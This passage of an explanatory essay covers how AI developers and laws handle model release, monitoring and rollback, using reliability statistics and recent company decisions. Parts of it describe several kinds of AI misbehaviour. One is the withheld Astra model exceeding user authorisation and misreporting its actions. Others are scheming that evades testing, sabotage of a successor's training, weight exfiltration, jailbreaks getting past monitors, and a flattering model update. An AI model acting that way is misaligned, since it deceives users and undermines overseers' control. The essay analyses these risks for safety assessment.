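The chat company would often be in a worse position, because it may have no reason to think new behaviour is safer. If people start using the assistant to manage their parents' prescriptions, they may ask about more drugs and more dangerous combinations. The company should treat this as a new use with little track record, even though the model hasn't changed.

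If 10,000 people ask an AI nearly the same question, their conversations are closer to one test than to 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examined what happens when an assessor is not sure that tests are independent. At first, confidence grew much as it would with independent tests. As the failure-free record grew longer, however, the most cautious estimate peaked and then fell towards zero, while the usual calculation would have kept rising towards certainty. A developer should therefore report how varied the conversations were as well as how many there were.

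The records also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered software that decides when a self-driving car needs an emergency intervention. The software can intervene unnecessarily or miss a real danger. They found that if the log records only that an error occurred, and not which kind, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. The chat company should therefore record whether each wrong dose was too high or too low, and for which drug.

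### When the model changes every few weeks

All these calculations assume the system stays the same. An AI developer may update its model every three weeks, and strictly speaking each update starts a new record.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that carrying over the old version's record can give optimistic results even when the new version is certain to be better. Suppose an old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail on every use. One successful use would prove that it was perfect. Now suppose its replacement is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000 uses. The replacement is clearly better, but one successful use is almost no evidence of which kind it is. An assessor who applied the old beliefs to the new system would wrongly take that one success as proof that it was perfect.

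Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, worked out how far a developer can rely on the old version's record as evidence that the new version is safe. Let *φ* be the developer's confidence that the change did not make the system less safe. Even if the old version had an unlimited record without failures, a cautious assessor can have a confidence of only *φ* in the new version before anyone uses it.

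The new version's own record can then add to this. If *φ* is 90% and the company wants to show that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 gives a wrong dose, it needs roughly 75,000 conversations without a wrong dose to reach 95% confidence and 240,000 to reach 99%. That is considerably fewer than it would need if it started again, but the reduction depends on an excellent old record and good evidence for *φ*.

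The result also depends on the kind of change. It holds if the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however safe the old one was. Adding a filter that can only block answers meets this condition, since the new system should give a wrong dose only where the old one would have. Retraining the model doesn't meet the condition, because it may fix some answers and spoil others.

If a developer knows only that retrained models are usually safer than the models they replace, a longer clean record for the old model can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. This is because the few updates that reduce safety might be the ones that replace an exceptionally safe model, and a long clean record makes it more likely that the old model was exceptionally safe.

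Small risks also add up. A company that updates its model every three weeks makes about 17 updates a year. If each update independently has a 1% chance of making the model less safe, there is about a 16% chance that at least one of them will. If the chance is 10% per update, that rises to about 83%.

A rollback has an advantage over a new correction because it restores a version with its own operating record, which may still be useful if the users and surrounding software have not changed much. A corrected model is a new version, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by an unknown amount. They added that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the corrected software for a long time. A developer who repairs a model under pressure should therefore give the repaired version a small release first.

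### Letting the evidence set the pace

A developer can write rules in advance that make each stage depend on what happened in the last. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an automated phased release that limits the "risk of ruin", the chance that total losses exceed a set budget. It divides this risk among the stages. The chance of ruin by the end of a stage is at most

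chance of ruin before the stage + (risk allowed in the stage × chance of no ruin before it)

With five stages and a 1% risk allowed in each, the total risk stays below 5%. If the evidence after one stage is poor, the developer has to keep the next stage small enough that its risk stays within 1%.

The amount of exposure a company can allow in the next stage depends heavily on its budget. Suppose the chat company has had 100,000 conversations without a wrong dose, and uses the 3/*n* rule to cautiously estimate the failure rate as three in 100,000. If it can accept up to 50 wrong doses in the next stage, it can allow about 1.3 million more conversations and have a 95% chance of staying within that limit. If it can't accept any, it can allow only about 1,700 with the same probability. Limited exposure is therefore an efficient way to earn confidence about small, countable harms, but for harms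 that must never happen, most of the confidence has to exist before release.

Such a schedule also works only if any losses show up before the next stage begins. If the company widens the release every week, it could reach all its users before the first patient falls ill.

A dynamic safety case, like the continually updated ones Lee and colleagues propose, applies the same principle to the whole safety argument. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of a system that should switch off its AI-based vision when the vision is unreliable. Engineers first estimate from testing how often the switch-off works. In operation, they count its successes and failures, use Bayesian inference to revise the estimate, and enter the result in a model of overall risk.

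The chat company could do this for its rollback. Suppose earlier tests gave the company as much confidence as 99 successes in 100 attempts, so it estimated a failure rate of 1%. If three of the next 50 rollbacks failed, the combined record would be 146 successes in 150, and the estimated failure rate would rise to 2.7%. The company would then recalculate the expected harm and might have to make its next release smaller.

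DNV proposes making these updates part of every model release. Engineers would ask which claims the change affects, which evidence is still valid and which tests they must repeat. This would prevent a company from relying on a safety case for a model it no longer runs. DNV presents the process as a way to avoid repeating work unnecessarily, but reports no trial of it.

As with a pilot, the updates are useful only if a bad result would stop the release, so someone outside the product team should have the authority to stop it.

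## What developers and laws accept today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they will have safeguards ready before they release a model that could help cause a catastrophe, and all three let monitoring and fast correction count towards those safeguards. The law mostly requires less. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have rules for the most capable models, but none requires a regulator to approve a model before people can use it.

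### Monitoring as a reason to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If a model's abilities reach the "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have these safeguards during development.

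To argue that misusers can't cause severe harm, OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims: the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, only trustworthy people have access, and OpenAI will catch misusers within an acceptable time, before they have done an unacceptable amount of harm. In principle, the third claim, "usage monitoring", could therefore justify releasing a model that answers dangerous requests, even without the other two.

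This is a detect-and-revert claim with a harm limit and a time budget, but OpenAI has not given a number for either. It does suggest suitable evidence. Red teams can measure how many harmful requests the monitors flag and how many flags are false. OpenAI can also set target times for staff to detect and act on misuse, compare them with past performance, and record how long it takes to patch a new jailbreak.

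These measurements are of little use without a limit on harm to compare them with. Suppose a company decides that no misuser should get more than 20 harmful answers. A misuser makes ten requests a day, the monitors have a 10% chance of flagging each one, and staff close the account 24 hours after the first flag. To stay within the limit, the monitors have to flag one of the first ten requests, which happens about 65% of the time if the chances are independent. If staff closed the account within six hours instead, the company would meet its limit about 83% of the time. With the original 24-hour delay but a 30% chance of flagging each request, it would meet the limit about 97% of the time.

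The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't discuss how much assurance would be enough, an omission that matters more when any one of several claims may suffice. It also questions whether behavioural tests can show that a model isn't scheming, because a scheming model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurs during testing.

OpenAI tracks an ability only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Its strictest requirements therefore apply to the harms that a rollback handles worst. Monitoring can still help with these harms if someone misusing the model needs weeks of answers before doing any damage. The framework doesn't cover failures like the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released nine days after publishing this version and then rolled back.

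The 2025 version also made safety drills a lower priority, in favour of continuous red-teaming. This is a poor trade for anyone relying on recovery, because red-teaming can show whether the monitors catch a misuser but not whether the staff on duty can withdraw a model outside working hours.

OpenAI has since had to apply the framework to more dangerous models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and said it was preparing a new version of the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model with Critical hacking ability. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI, which had written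 the standard and judged its own model against it, described stronger safeguards in the same announcement and released the model two days later.

### Anthropic's standard for fast detection

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

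One recommendation concerns models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on the model "and/or" measures to quickly detect and act on misuse. The developer would also need a strong case that jailbreaks can't "reliably, sustainably" get around these measures.

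The word "sustainably" could excuse many short-lived jailbreaks. A developer that always closed jailbreaks within three days could argue that none was sustainable, but in the earlier exposure model, a misuser with a two-day project would finish before the jailbreak was closed. The developer therefore also needs evidence of how long the dangerous project takes. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

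Anthropic also wants developers to argue that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. It adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. This is plausible if an AI quietly corrupts the training of its successor, since developers who noticed could train the successor again. It is less plausible if an AI sends a copy of its weights to someone else, because developers could not get the copy back even if they noticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sensibly makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats, and concludes in both cases that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe.

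Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. It promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it may not cover smaller updates until the next report. A developer that updated its model every three weeks would make four to eight updates between reports. As explained earlier, even a small update can make a clean record less relevant.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review only if a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. About once a year, it also commissions a check of whether it followed its procedures, but this does not examine whether the results were safe. This is why Buhl and colleagues wanted safety cases to be about outcomes.

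According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy originally committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed this commitment, arguing that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to delay in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads its competitors in building a highly capable model, and says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

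OpenAI has a similar exception. It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided it first judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and it remains more protective than the rival. Both companies' worry about competition is reasonable. But a danger can be unacceptable even if a new model adds little to it, so anyone judging a safety claim should ask whether the developer is claiming that the danger is acceptable or only that its model adds little to it.

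Google DeepMind comes closest to the traditional method. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, which the company reviews before an external launch. Possible safeguards include monitoring, closing accounts, and detecting and patching jailbreaks. The reviewers work for the company, whereas under Cullen's rules a regulator made the decision about an oil platform.

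### Duties before and after release

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers who sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable, and to send their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU therefore combines the developer's own justification for a release with a power to reverse it.

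The American laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and carries a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

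| Rule | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluate the model and reduce serious risks. Signatories of the code must judge the remaining risk acceptable | Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code. The Commission can require withdrawal |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
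| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar disclosure | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws build on what developers were already doing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices match the Californian law and the European code, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of those practices. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If a company wrote that it would patch every known jailbreak within three days, it could face a penalty for taking ten. But this also gives companies a reason to make vaguer commitments, such as patching jailbreaks "promptly".

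### Why a reporting deadline is not a response time

A reporting deadline limits the time between a developer learning of an incident and telling the authorities. Response time runs from the start of the failure until the correction takes effect. A developer can therefore meet a reporting deadline while the failure is still harming people, or correct a failure in an hour and then miss the deadline.

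The company that gave out wrong medicine doses learned of them after 30 hours. If it then had 72 hours to report the fault, and waited until the deadline to report and correct it, 102 hours would have passed and about 425 people would have received a wrong dose. With a 15-day deadline, the number would be about 1,625, compared with the company's own limit of 50.

These deadlines might not apply to the wrong doses. California's deadline applies only to "critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone. The European code covers serious harm to a person's health, but only for the most powerful models. Many of the failures that a developer could most easily detect and reverse therefore don't have to be reported under the American laws.

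The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so slow detection does not make a report late. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in nine days after it happened. A 72-hour deadline starting on that day would have expired twelve days after the break-in. Such deadlines don't limit how much harm occurs before the report, but the report can still warn other developers and let a regulator check whether the correction worked.

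A developer can also quote a much shorter time that leaves out most of the response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. That would have made little difference in July, when the alert came eight days after the break-in and staff took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. The same report describes a more useful change. The work now stops automatically, without waiting for an order, if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

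### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI was concerned about whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and how it reported back to them.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, explained that reporting back accurately means telling the user what the model did and what it failed to complete. An inaccurate report can deceive the user whether or not the model intended it to. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly said what it meant by these concerns.

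Detect-and-revert would have been particularly weak against this combination of faults. An agent that exceeds its permissions may send a message that can't be recalled or delete a file that can't be restored, and an agent that misreports its actions makes the damage harder to notice. Holding the model back avoided both problems but caused a delay.

All three academics quoted here welcomed the decision, but two did not want to rely on companies to make such decisions voluntarily. Barez called for independent oversight. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the cause, so OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement holds in other situations. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield remarked that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less changes, and wanted governments to lead on regulation.

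Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision but leaves out how often the failure happens. Baronchelli acknowledged that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### Anthropic pauses general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He said the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes this explanation but treats the pause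 as part of a separate decision to delay training the next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) covers that decision.

Releasing first and correcting later would have made little sense here, because the faulty part was meant to do the detecting. The company's record, described earlier, also suggests that safeguards working during a conversation stop more misuse than later bans do. The pause does not make existing models safer, since people can still use them.

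Amodei presents such delays as costly, but they may not always be. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Nolan also notes that the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who were once its closest allies.

One of the critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that staying in the lead also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that a company in second place could still set a good example. Someone could accept this criticism of Anthropic's whole strategy and still think the pause was right.

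Outsiders would need to know what the filters must achieve to judge when the pause should end. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a tool that could help, an automated system for finding jailbreaks in the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic wanted the system to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, and declared this goal complete in October. The company could announce in advance, for example, that it will resume releases only after the system has searched for a month without finding a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests.

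### Laws that would block or reverse a release

Amodei wants legislation that goes beyond disclosure. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he takes the Federal Aviation Administration as a model and argues that the release of an AI model that does not meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism.

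To block a release, a regulator needs evidence before anyone is exposed to the system. Reversing a release is detect-and-revert run by the government, and would need the same preparation as a company's own rollback. The aviation authority had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, but it relied on a poor estimate of how pilots would react and let the plane keep flying. An AI regulator would need its own evidence about failures, as well as the power to act on it.

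The details of the legislation could weaken that power. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic had circulated a draft in Congress under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would reverse the burden of proof in a safety case, because a model would stay available if nobody knew whether it was safe. People would also keep using a released model while the court decided.

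*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the most advanced development. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but prefers to block the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist. This would give companies a reason to build the safeguards sooner. A federal centre could decide when a pause was necessary.

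Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the regulations. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and he and Amodei think liability alone is not enough. Liability works for harms that money can make up for, but a company might be unable to pay after a large enough catastrophe.

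Amodei runs a company that these rules would govern, and strict rules might also burden smaller competitors. Barez raised a related concern about AI companies capturing regulation for their own benefit. As a safeguard, an independent body could choose the evaluators and set the standard a model must meet, instead of leaving this to the developers.
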